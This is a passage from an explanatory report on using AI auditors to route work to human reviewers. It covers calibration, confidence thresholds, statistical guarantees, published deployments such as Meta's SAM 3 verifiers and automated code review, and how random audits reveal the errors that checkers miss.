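Calibration is measured across a group of cases, so it can hide large errors in confidence within that group. Suppose an auditor gives each of 1,000 invoices a 90% chance of being coded correctly. In fact, 780 of the 800 utility bills are coded correctly, but only 120 of the 200 supermarket receipts are. With 900 correct codes in total, the auditor is perfectly calibrated overall, although it is far too confident about the receipts. Northeastern University's article makes the general point that 90% confidence refers to "comparable" cases, and invoices can be comparable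 in many ways.

An auditor also has to rank right codes above wrong ones. If it gave every invoice in the running example a 96% chance of being right, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which to check. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, measured this ranking at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, for models that read fields such as dates and amounts from invoices and order forms. A model's stated confidence was higher for a correctly read field than for a misread one only 55% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model five times and counting how often its answers matched was no better, because for many errors it gave the same wrong value each time.

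They then trained a small separate model on other evidence: whether the text was legible, whether the value was in its usual place for similar documents, whether the amounts added up and whether a second model read the same value. This raised the figure to between 91% and more than 99%. With a threshold meant to limit errors to 10% of automatically approved fields, the system could approve 49% to 72% of fields, up from 0.1% to 7.0% with the models' own confidence signals. A 10% error rate would be far too high for the expense codes in the running example, because only 4% of them are wrong before any check. But the result suggests that an auditor gains a lot from evidence beyond the worker's own confidence.

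### Choosing a threshold

The simplest routing rule is a confidence threshold, below which every invoice goes to a reviewer. The following invented figures divide the 100,000 invoices from the first example by the auditor's confidence in their codes:

| Confidence that the code is right | Invoices | Wrong codes | Checks per wrong code found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| 50–70% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 |
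| 70–90% | 3,000 | 600 | 5 |
| 90–98% | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Above 98% | 82,000 | 300 | 273 |

A threshold of 90% sends 8,000 invoices to reviewers and leaves 800 wrong codes, as in the first example. Whether that is the right choice depends on what errors cost. Suppose a check costs £1 and a wrong code in the books costs £10 on average. The 90% threshold then costs £8,000 for checks and £8,000 for errors, or £16,000 in total. A threshold of 70% would cost £19,000, and one of 98% would cost £21,000.

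If reviewers are always right and the auditor is calibrated, a check saves money when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the check. With a £1 check and a £10 error, the break-even confidence is 1 − £1/£10, or 90%. If a wrong code cost £100, it would be 99%. The true cost of a wrong code varies between invoices, since miscoding can expose a business to tax penalties, as Ceccherini and colleagues note.

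*Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model*, a 2021 paper, describes a real example of this choice, for 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes. Checking the least certain 3% to 4% of images removed the most errors, and checking more brought diminishing returns. The team chose a threshold of 65%, which sent 68,000 images (2.93%) to people and gave an estimated accuracy of 97%.

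To fill in a table like the one above, the firm needs reviewers' verdicts on invoices at every confidence level, including those the auditor would pass. Random audits supply these verdicts, whereas using only escalated invoices would bias the results. Even with an unbiased sample, a threshold can look safe by chance.

### A guarantee for the items that nobody checks

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold that allows for bad luck. Their auditor is a language model that judges which of two AI answers people would prefer. It decides an item itself only if its confidence is at least λ. The method chooses λ so that

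P(the model agrees with people | its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the rate of disagreement that the user accepts. The promise holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 10%, up to one in ten samples of human verdicts may produce a threshold that breaks it.

For the invoices, the firm would start with 500 that reviewers have already checked and try the strictest threshold first. At some lower threshold, the auditor might pass 400 of them, 8 with wrong codes. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. A standard calculation puts the true rate at no more than about 3.2%, with 90% confidence. The firm can therefore promise 96% agreement at this threshold, but not 98%. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as this upper limit stays within α.

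The margin for sampling error mattered. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different samples. When they took GPT-4's stated confidence at face value, they met the target in 0.1% of runs. When they used a threshold that merely looked good enough on the sample, they met it in 54%. The full method, which includes the margin, met it in 91%.

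In the full method, Jung and colleagues also improved the measure of confidence by prompting the model several times, each time with a few different examples of human choices, and averaging the resulting probabilities. On another dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to about 10. Cheaper models judged the easy items and passed the rest to stronger ones, so GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the automatic judgments.

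The models could decide fewer items when they were required to agree with people more often. One test set the threshold using human verdicts on different chatbots from those being evaluated. The models could decide 91% of items at a target of 75% agreement, 72% at 80%, 55% at 85% and 32% at 90%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well decide more. Part of the difficulty lies in the task itself, because people also disagreed with one another more often on the items the models left undecided.

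Several conditions limit what the guarantee means for invoices:

- The sample has to resemble the invoices that come later. The test with different chatbots shows that the method can survive a moderate change, but a new tax rule could change much more.
- Agreement with reviewers is not the same as being right. If most reviewers code late fees wrongly, an auditor that agrees with them meets the guarantee.
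- The promise covers the average of all passed invoices. The auditor could be wrong about every one of the director's grocery receipts and still meet a 96% target, because there are so few of them.
- Higher confidence has to mean fewer disagreements, at least roughly.
- The items in the sample have to be independent of one another.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* how the last two conditions can fail. They asked models to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers instead of 2. With more options, confidence became a worse guide. When one model judged summaries, the stricter of two thresholds gave lower agreement in 14% of threshold pairs with 5 options and 34% with 20.

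They fixed this by having the model make a shortlist and then choose from it. If the shortlist contains people's choice 95% of the time and the model picks correctly from it 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is about 90%. The problem could affect a worker that chooses among dozens of expense codes. An auditor that only predicts "accept" or "correct" largely avoids it because it has just two options.

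*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines grouped items, in this case several attempts by AI agents at each task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. On one dataset, the standard calculation allowed a model to decide 98% of attempts automatically. When Gan and colleagues drew new samples of whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of them, instead of the guaranteed 5%. *Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE* (2026), a similar method for comparing pairs of answers, use the same calculation. Invoices from one supplier may also be right or wrong together, so a firm should sample and analyse them by supplier.

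The remedy in the agent study was to account for whole tasks when setting the threshold. A small 4-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts about earlier attempts could then decide 30% of tool-use attempts and 59% of web attempts, with errors in at most 10% of those decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, could decide 70% of the web attempts but none of the tool-use attempts. Adjusting its confidence scores without changing their order would not have helped, because the same attempts would have stayed at the top and bottom. These savings came almost entirely from automatically rejecting failures. An invoice auditor saves work mainly by passing correct codes, so the percentages don't apply to it.

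Other successors are designed to leave fewer items undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain items in a second mode before abstaining, so the model can decide more items under the same kind of guarantee. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the averaged confidence with a trained estimate, and met its targets more reliably on all four datasets.

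### When a person would do better

A confidence threshold sends people the items the machine is likely to get wrong, but a person might do no better on them. *Learning to defer* also estimates how likely the person is to be right. With the costs used above, an item is worth escalating when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than 10 percentage points.

Suppose the worker has a 60% chance of being right about a supermarket receipt, and the same chance for an electricity bill with a new vendor code. A reviewer who sees only the receipt also has a 60% chance of being right about it, so the check wastes £1. For the electricity bill, the reviewer's chance is 99%, and the check prevents an expected £3.90 of damage. To learn this difference, the firm needs some invoices whose right codes it knows independently of the reviewer, because a stack that treats every reviewer's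 verdict as correct has no record of reviewers' mistakes.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested a simpler version at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), on a task that the AI did better than people overall. The AI and paid online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched the most common one. People judged the sentences for which this share was 62% or less.

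| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| Same, with people seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. That difference, about 30 sentences, accounts for the whole gain in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Sending people many more sentences would have lowered accuracy, because the AI was more accurate than the raters where it was confident. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they measured, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

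Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Raters who saw search results and quotations without a verdict also did better where the AI was right, and they did not do measurably worse where it was wrong. This suggests showing the reviewer of an escalated invoice the bank record and similar past invoices before the auditor's opinion.

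In a later round, after raters had gained practice, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Letting people judge the uncertain sentences still gave higher accuracy (90.3%) than the AI alone. The best threshold and the best form of help both depend on how good the reviewers are, so a firm would have to keep measuring its reviewers as well as its models.

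In an online discussion of this work, a commenter argued that people often give inconsistent answers. The commenter also argued, much like Christiano, that if an AI could predict a human committee's decision, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people would still have to find out whether the predictions were accurate, and that even if they were, some checks would have to continue because people's values change.

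## What have working systems saved, and at what accuracy?

Most of the tests described so far ran on fixed sets of examples. Companies have also given automated auditors real work that people would otherwise do, such as checking image labels, phone calls and code. Few publish both how much work this saved and how many errors got through. Meta's account of SAM 3 comes closest to reporting both. Meta used human corrections to retrain both the worker and its auditors in that system.

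### Meta's image-labelling engine

SAM 3 takes an image and a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and marks every matching object. The marked area is the object's *mask*. To train the model, Meta needed millions of images with correct masks, so Carion and colleagues built an engine in which early versions of SAM 3 act as the worker. One model suggests a phrase for an image, and SAM 3 proposes masks. A quality check then accepts or rejects each mask, and a completeness check tests whether the accepted masks cover every matching object. If they do, the labels go into the dataset. Otherwise, a person adds, removes or redraws masks.

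Suppose a photo contains three striped cats, and the model has marked two of them and a cushion. The quality check rejects the cushion, the completeness check fails the image because one cat is unmarked, and a person then marks the third cat.

At first, people did both checks. Once this had produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, Carion and colleagues used the human verdicts to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a Meta model that reads images and text, into an AI verifier for each check. People's repairs also became training data, with hand-drawn masks as examples of good masks and finished repairs as examples of complete sets. Over the next two phases, the team retrained SAM 3 13 times and updated the verifiers three times.

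The final stage of the verifiers' training used around ten million human-labelled examples. At 8,920 verdicts a week, the invoice firm would need more than 20 years to collect that many.

The verifiers ended up about as accurate as people:

| | People | AI verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mask quality | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Completeness | 81.8% | 81.1% |

Carion and colleagues treated the majority vote of several annotators as the right answer in this test. To measure human accuracy, they held out one annotator's answer on each item and compared it with the majority of the others. On mask quality, a single annotator disagreed with the majority a quarter of the time. The verifier predicted the majority slightly better than one person did, though the majority can be wrong.

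The averages also don't show how results differed between kinds of image. On completeness, the verifier scored lower than people on a set of common objects (88.4% against 91.5%) but higher on a set of stock photos (76.8% against 73.8%).

To measure the time saved, the team had annotators label the same food and drink images in four ways. The table gives the seconds of human work per image-phrase pair.

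| | Phrase matches something | Phrase matches nothing | Average for Meta's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws every mask | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from the model's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do both checks and the repairs | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers do the checks, people do the repairs | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The AI verifiers cut human time from 50 seconds to 23, or 46% of what it had been. That is about a quarter of the time needed to draw every mask by hand, but much of this larger saving came from splitting the job into two checks and a repair, which saved 36 seconds before any AI verifier was added.

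The savings also depend on how often the phrase matches something in the image. In 88.5% of Meta's pairs it doesn't, because SAM 3 has to learn not to mark things that are absent. Confirming an absence is easy to automate, and these pairs account for about three quarters of the time the verifiers saved. If half of the phrases had matched something, the verifiers would have cut the average time from about 119 seconds to 79, a saving of only a third. Most of the remaining human time goes on images where the phrase matches and a person may have to draw masks.

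Carion and colleagues say that the labels from all four methods are of similar quality, but they infer this from the verifiers' accuracy scores and did not count errors in the four sets of labels. The inference is weakest for completeness. In a new domain, the quality verifier usually matches people straight away, but the completeness verifier is typically worse than people until it has learned from thousands of labels from that domain. None of the models in the timing test had trained on these food and drink images, so the 23-second method may have passed more incomplete labels than the 50-second one. An invoice firm that took on its first hospital client might likewise need a new batch of human labels before it could trust the auditor there.

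### Leaving people out, and moving to video

The team also tried to do without human repairs. They generated labels for food and drink images, used the AI verifiers to remove the bad ones and trained SAM 3 on the rest. When they mixed these labels with an equal amount of earlier, high-quality data that people had already corrected, the model did almost as well as one trained on new labels that people had checked and repaired, and it caught up as the amount of data grew. The gap was larger when they trained on the unrepaired labels alone, mainly because nobody had added the missing objects.

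A broader comparison used a smaller version of the model and a score from 0 to 100 that combines recognising whether something is present with marking it correctly. People scored 70.8. Trained only on public datasets, the model scored 23.7. Adding labels without human repair raised this to 32.8, while adding human-repaired data instead raised it to 45.5. Part of the difference between these two results arose because the unrepaired labels covered fewer kinds of image. The first fifth of the repaired data brought the score to 42.2, and the rest added only 3.3 points.

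Carion and colleagues also used the verifiers after training, to filter the output of the full SAM 3 model. This raised the model's score from 54.0 to 62.3, compared with 72.8 for people. Auditors trained on human verdicts thus closed nearly half of the gap between the model and people, with no person checking the results.

On video, the model's proposals slowed annotators down. Annotators took 2,307 seconds (38 minutes) to mark the matching objects in a clip by hand. Checking and repairing the model's proposals took them 3,221 seconds (54 minutes), 40% longer, though they marked 9% more objects. This comparison didn't include an AI verifier, and people verified all of the video data that Meta collected.

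As the models improved, a growing share of image labels needed no human work. Meta used the time saved to label harder images, with crowded scenes and tiny or rare objects. The project therefore produced more data per hour of human work, but it can't show how much human work would have fallen if the task had stayed the same.

### When an auditor saves work by missing errors

Infinitus Systems uses AI to phone health insurers and ask what a patient's policy covers. A live system extracts facts from the call, and reviewers used to verify the less reliable ones. In *Auto Review*, Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025) tested auditors that read the transcript afterwards and approve each fact or send it to a reviewer. They used 9,456 calls and three facts that the live system often got wrong: the name of the insurer's agent (10.8% wrong), the call's reference number (12.9%) and the patient's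 group number (9.8%).

They report each auditor's precision (the share of approved values that are right) and recall (the share of right values that it approves), along with the F1 score, which combines the two. Together with the error rates, these figures give a rough estimate of what would happen to 1,000 reference numbers, of which 129 are wrong:

| Auditor | F1 score | Numbers that people check | Wrong numbers approved |
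|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 93.1 | 0 | 129 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 96.6 | 77 | 57 |
| XGBoost, a model built from decision trees | 90.9 | 223 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5, extracting the number afresh | 52.4 | 682 | 7 |

The estimate assumes that the error rate in the test calls was the same as in the whole dataset. By F1 score, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was the best auditor for all three items. People would have to check only 77 numbers, but the model would miss 44% of the wrong numbers. It would also miss nearly three quarters of the incorrect names for agents. F1 is a poor guide here because most values are already right, so an auditor can score well by approving almost everything. Approving every number without reading the transcript would get a higher F1 score than XGBoost.

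The Gemini auditor in the last row extracts the number from the transcript again without access to the live system's answer, which is approved only if the two match. It raises many false alarms because a small transcription error can cause a mismatch, but few wrong numbers get through. Qamar and colleagues suggest this method for facts where an error could seriously affect a customer, and the more permissive method for the rest.

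XGBoost and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 learned from past corrections, in the form of values that reviewers had verified. The team also had a language model use the verified values to repair old transcripts, then trained another model on the results to fix errors in new ones. The team ran only one round of training, on calls from February to early July 2024, and tested on calls from the following week, so the results don't show whether further rounds would keep reducing the workload.

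The company measured the accuracy itself, against its own reviewers' verdicts. Qamar and colleagues say that the full production system has further checks and is significantly more precise, but they don't give its error rate or the hours it saves. The models are also old, and a current one might offer a much better trade-off.

### Two decades of sampling what lawyers discard

Lawyers have more experience than most people with the errors a model misses. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, a model learns from their decisions and ranks the rest, and the lawyers mark more. After several rounds, they read the documents the model ranks as likely to be relevant and set the rest aside. They then read a random sample of the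 documents they set aside. The share of this sample that is relevant is the *elusion rate*.

In 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, approved such a plan for about three million emails in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe. After seven rounds of training, lawyers would read 2,399 random documents from the discarded pile.

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011) compared this kind of review with having people read everything, using five search tasks from a public evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A team led by Cormack did four of the tasks with a model that learned from reviewers' decisions, and a company did the fifth with rules written by experts. People read only 1.9% of the documents on average. These searches found 77% of the relevant documents, while people who read everything found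 59%. The organisers, rather than the competing teams, decided which documents were relevant, so this evidence is more independent than a company's report on its own product.

The searches required 98% less reading than human review and missed fewer relevant documents, which makes this one of the strongest results in favour of automated auditing. They still missed almost a quarter of the relevant documents, and they compared well partly because exhausted human readers miss so many.

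The elusion rate can also make a search look better than it is. Suppose 20,000 of a million documents are relevant. Lawyers read the 30,000 that the model ranks highest, and 16,000 of these are relevant. Of the 970,000 discarded documents, 4,000 are relevant, so the elusion rate is only 0.4%, but the search has missed 20% of the relevant documents. An invoice firm could make the same mistake by reporting that 99% of the invoices its auditor passed are right, when the worker had already got 96% right without an auditor. Fraud screening has a similar problem, because investigators mostly see the payments that a model flags.

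In a lawsuit, unlike in invoice coding, what counts as relevant depends on the dispute, so lawyers usually have to train a new model for each case. The human work decreases as a case proceeds, then starts again with the next one.

### Auditors that work from written rules

*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber AI Solutions, which sells data labelling, used prompted models to check human workers. Annotators write sample conversations that have to follow a client's guidelines. A language model splits the guidelines into single rules, and the system checks the conversation against each one while the annotator is still working, typically within 2.3 seconds. Ordinary code checks the format, a small model checks simple rules such as "no profanity", and a larger model judges qualities such as tone.

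During a month of use, annotators accepted 82% of the system's flags and fixed those errors. They dismissed the other 18% as false alarms. In the invoice example, 60% of the auditor's flags are false alarms.

The 82% measures precision, as judged by the annotators whose work the system was criticising. An annotator may accept a doubtful flag because changing a word is quicker than deciding whether the flag is right. The figure doesn't measure how many errors the system missed or how much later checking it prevented. Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the interface, annotators' growing experience and shifts in project difficulty may have affected the figure.

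They measured misses only on artificial conversations, each with one deliberate error:

| Kind of rule | Share of flags that were right | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 100% | 100% |
| Simple | 91% | 82% |
| Subjective | 40% | 88% |

For rules about tone or cultural setting, three out of five flags were wrong, so the system presents its flags as suggestions that annotators can ignore. The models work from prompts, so dismissing a flag doesn't train them to avoid the same false alarm.

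*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a project in which agents translate formulas from a large mathematical reference work into the proof-checking language Lean. Prompted auditors review the translations after a set of automatic checks. A translation can be valid Lean but differ in meaning from the original, so one check has language models compare the meanings, another puts numbers into both sides of an equation, and a third looks for statements that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other.

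The following table compares these checks with a single verdict from GPT-5.5 on three sets of translations:

| | GPT-5.5: miss rate | GPT-5.5: false-alarm rate | All checks: miss rate | All checks: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own formulas | 9.7% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 45.1% |
| Graduate-level problems | 9.4% | 11.4% | 2.8% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 12.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 14.7% |

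The extra checks caught many more errors but also raised more false alarms. If people had to examine every flag, the false alarms could cancel out the savings. At the false-alarm rate for the project's own formulas, an invoice firm would have to check nearly half of its invoices.

The auditor agents are partly meant to reduce this work by fixing the simple mistakes among the flagged items before an expert sees the rest. Each corrected translation goes through the automatic checks again, and it enters the library only if it passes or a person approves it.

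The project completed around 1,000 entries in two person-months. The size of the saving is unknown because the project reports no comparison with the same work done without auditors, and its accuracy figures cover the automatic checks, not the auditors' repairs.

In the set of graduate-level problems, the numerical check also flagged 41 statements that the dataset labels as correct. Experts found real defects in all 41, often in the original mathematics rather than the translation. An auditor trained on those labels would have learned to accept these statements. The numerical check caught the defects because it tests the mathematics directly instead of predicting what a reviewer would say.

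### Code review with fewer people

Traditionally, another engineer reads each change before it enters a company's shared code. AI has made this practice much harder to keep up. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By October, Anthropic's model Claude was writing roughly 90% of the code for the company's programming tool, Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

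Anthropic first used automated review to add checks on code changes. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a team of AI agents that search each change for bugs, try to rule out false alarms and rank the remaining findings by severity. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. A person still had to approve each change.

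By July, the Claude Code team had begun to remove people from some reviews, according to two team members interviewed in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). People reviewed everything at first. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for certain files where the automated reviewer seemed to catch every issue. Claude alone now reviews many changes to the outer layers of the product, while named engineers still check all changes to the most critical parts.

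The team also improves the reviewer after failures. If a change causes an incident, the team works out how the reviewer could have caught it and adds the change to a permanent set of tests that later versions must pass, including those that use a new model. Developers repair safety classifiers, which screen AI systems for harmful content, in a similar way. Engineers make these improvements themselves, so the process is slower and more deliberate than in a system that retrains automatically on each correction.

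In October, Wang and two colleagues (2026) wrote in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that engineers have to undo). Any claim of saved work has to meet a similar condition, that accuracy stays the same. But incidents and reverts include only the errors that somebody discovers, so a flaw that goes unnoticed for a year won't appear in either figure until then.

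The 54% and the 1% both describe what the reviewer flags. The best published evidence on what it misses comes from a test on earlier failures of claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic estimated that automated review would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible. Those bugs had already got past the company's checks at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer probably misses less than two thirds of all bugs. Catching a third of the bugs that those checks missed is a real improvement, but the estimate also suggests that a person who relies on the automated review alone will let some serious bugs through.

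Automated review can also waste effort. InfoQ reports that one change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that an automated reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. This takes little human time, but it uses computing power and delays the work.

OpenAI trained a model specifically for code review, and it checks every proposed change within the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a reviewer that keeps bothering them. In their formula, a comment is worth making if

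P(right) × saving − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then speak up whenever it is more than about 21% sure.

Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's own coding system and 53% for human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, though they give no figure. They treat engineers' reactions as evidence of the reviewer's quality and don't describe using them to retrain it.

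Accepting more misses makes sense if a person also reads each change. Otherwise, the missed bugs go into the product. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee.

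## How few human checks are enough to know the error rate?

If reviewers check only what the auditor flags, nobody sees the errors it misses. Those errors never become training data, and the firm doesn't count them when it measures its error rate. This is called the selective labels problem, where the choice of what to check determines which answers people learn. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases them, so it has no such record for anyone held in jail. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same obstacle for AI systems, where the data for testing a new system come from the decision process it would improve.

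Suppose the invoice firm stops its random audits. The worker still gets 4,000 of 100,000 codes wrong, but one week the auditor retrains badly and its miss rate rises from 20% to 50%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Corrections that reviewers make | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong codes left in the books | 800 | 2,000 |
| Error rate that the firm sees | 3.2% | 2.0% |

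The books now contain two and a half times as many wrong codes as before, but the firm sees corrections fall by more than a third and may well conclude that the worker is improving. The next round of training also includes fewer corrections, and none for the kinds of error that the auditor always misses.

Averaging over everything people checked would overstate the error rate. In the first invoice example, reviewers corrected 3,208 of the 8,920 invoices they saw, or 36%, which is nine times the worker's true error rate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that more checks of the same kind don't help. In its example, the true outcomes average 0.5, but people check every item that a model scores above 0.5 and only a small share of the rest. If that share is 1%, the average outcome among the checked items approaches about 0.745 as people check more items.

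Random audits let the firm correct for this with weights. Reviewers see every flagged invoice, so each error they find there counts once. They see only a random 1% of the passed invoices, so each error there counts as 100. That gives 3,200 + 8 × 100 = 4,000 wrong codes, the true number. The method requires every invoice to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked, and passed invoices would have no chance without random audits.

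### When past corrections decide where people look

The bias can grow if the firm uses its records to direct the next round of checks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in software that uses records of past crime to decide where to send police officers. It models the process as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

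If both areas have the same crime rate, the shares of red and black balls settle at values that depend on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the police may end up spending 90% of their days in one of two identical areas. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the police eventually go only to the area with 11%. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols in proportion to crime, a split of about 48 to 52.

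Reports from residents soften this effect, because they come in whether or not an officer is there, but they don't eliminate it. The remedy is to discard more of the discoveries from places that officers visit more often. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those in the other area. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. It received all of them under the ordinary urn model, but its share settled near the right level under the corrected one. The same correction also helped PredPol, a commercial policing system, though its predictions stayed noisy.

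An invoice firm could create such a loop by sending reviewers to the clients with the most corrections last month. The reviewers would find more errors there just because they checked more invoices. The loop in the urn model keeps growing because the model counts crimes but not visits, so the firm should divide the number of corrections by the number of invoices checked. It still can't calculate an error rate for a client whose invoices nobody checks.

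The US tax authority, the IRS, has kept random and targeted checks separate. Stanford HAI's article *How an Active Learning System Can Help Close the U.S. Tax Gap* (2020) describes the method, which dates from the 1970s. The IRS reviews a random sample of tax returns line by line and uses the results to build a risk model. It then uses the model to pick returns for regular audits, but doesn't feed the results of those audits back into the selection.

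This protects the model from a runaway loop but also makes it depend entirely on the random sample, which had shrunk from 50,000 returns at its peak to several thousand by 2020. The article suggests that this decline probably leads to more audits that find nothing. A Stanford team proposed a system that would learn from every audit and so could learn more from the same number of audits. But to estimate unpaid tax across all returns, the IRS would still need to know how likely each return was to be selected.

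### Why a lottery works

In Christiano's scheme, a lottery picks which decisions to label only after the model has made them. If the model could detect a difference between the labelled cases and the rest, it could predict the lottery better than chance, which contradicts the assumption that the lottery is unpredictable. A model that behaves well on the labelled cases should therefore also behave well in use.

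This matters most for shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. An auditor trained only on escalated invoices, where those from familiar suppliers happen to be coded correctly, may learn to trust familiar suppliers everywhere. With a random sample, a shortcut that fails on 2% of live invoices also fails on about 2% of the training examples, so training can correct it. In the Arbital article on this scheme, Christiano wrote that truly unpredictable selection would usually be overkill, and that developers could often use something less demanding. Its main value was showing that an almost perfectly robust solution exists with fairly little overhead.

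However, this argument is about averages. If one invoice in 100,000 has a peculiar error, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, so the model won't be trained on it and the firm won't find out about it. What the firm can establish from a random sample therefore depends on the sample's size.

### What it costs to show a low error rate

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen codes that the auditor has passed and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

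| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Share of 100,000 invoices | Share of 10 million invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 30% | 0.3% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of invoices, unless the sample is a large part of the total. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, which cost £3,000 at £1 each. That is 3p per invoice for 100,000 invoices and 0.03p for 10 million. The strong claim requires only that the share of invoices checked falls, which happens as volume grows. But a firm that made ten random checks a week would need almost six years of checks without an error to show a rate below 0.1%.

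Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly patients were monitored for it. For invoices, the rule likewise puts a limit only on the rate of errors that reviewers would notice, and reviewers can make mistakes.

The table also applies only if the sample contains no errors, which is unlikely unless the true error rate is far below the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, the chance that 3,000 checks find no errors is only 22%. To have about an 80% chance of passing at that rate, the firm would need roughly 19,000 checks and could accept up to 12 errors.

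The random audits in the first invoice example are far less precise than this. Reviewers checked 920 passed invoices and found 8 wrong codes, which is consistent with an error rate from about 0.4% to 1.7%. The firm would know only that between 350 and 1,600 wrong codes had passed that week.

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If the firm wants to rule out a 0.1% error rate separately for each of 12 expense codes, it needs 36,000 clean checks. To have 95% confidence in all 12 results at once, it needs about 66,000. An ordinary random sample may include too few invoices from a small group to give a useful estimate of its error rate. If 100 of the week's 100,000 invoices are supermarket receipts from owner-run companies, 3,000 random checks will include about three of them. The firm would do better to draw a separate sample from that group.

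The checking also has to start again after each change, and a stack that retrains weekly is a slightly different system every week. A firm can combine checks from several versions only if it assumes that newer versions are no worse than older ones. It could instead keep one version in use until it has enough checks, but the stack would then learn more slowly.

### Getting more from each human label

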